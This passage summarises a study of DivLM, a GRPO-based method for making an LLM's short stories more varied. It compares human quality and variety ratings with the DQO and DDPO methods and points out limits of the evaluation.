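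Human ratings are a better test. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) reports them for DivLM, a method that first trains Llama-3.1-8B on fiction and then applies GRPO with groups of ten stories. A language model labels each story's genre, tone and style, and the diversity reward favors an even mix of labels and names that the other stories do not use. A story earns this reward only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no commentary about itself.

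Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for variety. The researchers compared it with DQO and DDPO, two other training methods that encourage variety.

| Method | Quality, human rating | Variety, human rating | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 | 0.236 |
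| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 | 0.226 |

DDPO's stories were the most varied by embedding distance, but people rated them barely more varied than DQO's. Almost none of DDPO's stories were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people give little credit for variety among bad stories. Embedding distance was also a poor training reward. When it replaced the labels in DivLM, the stories were just as far apart by that measure but no more varied in style than the original model's.

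The ratings show that a policy can write varied stories without the severe loss of quality seen with DDPO. But the raters did not judge stories from the original model or from a policy trained with GRPO on quality alone, so their ratings cannot show whether DivLM lost any quality in gaining variety.
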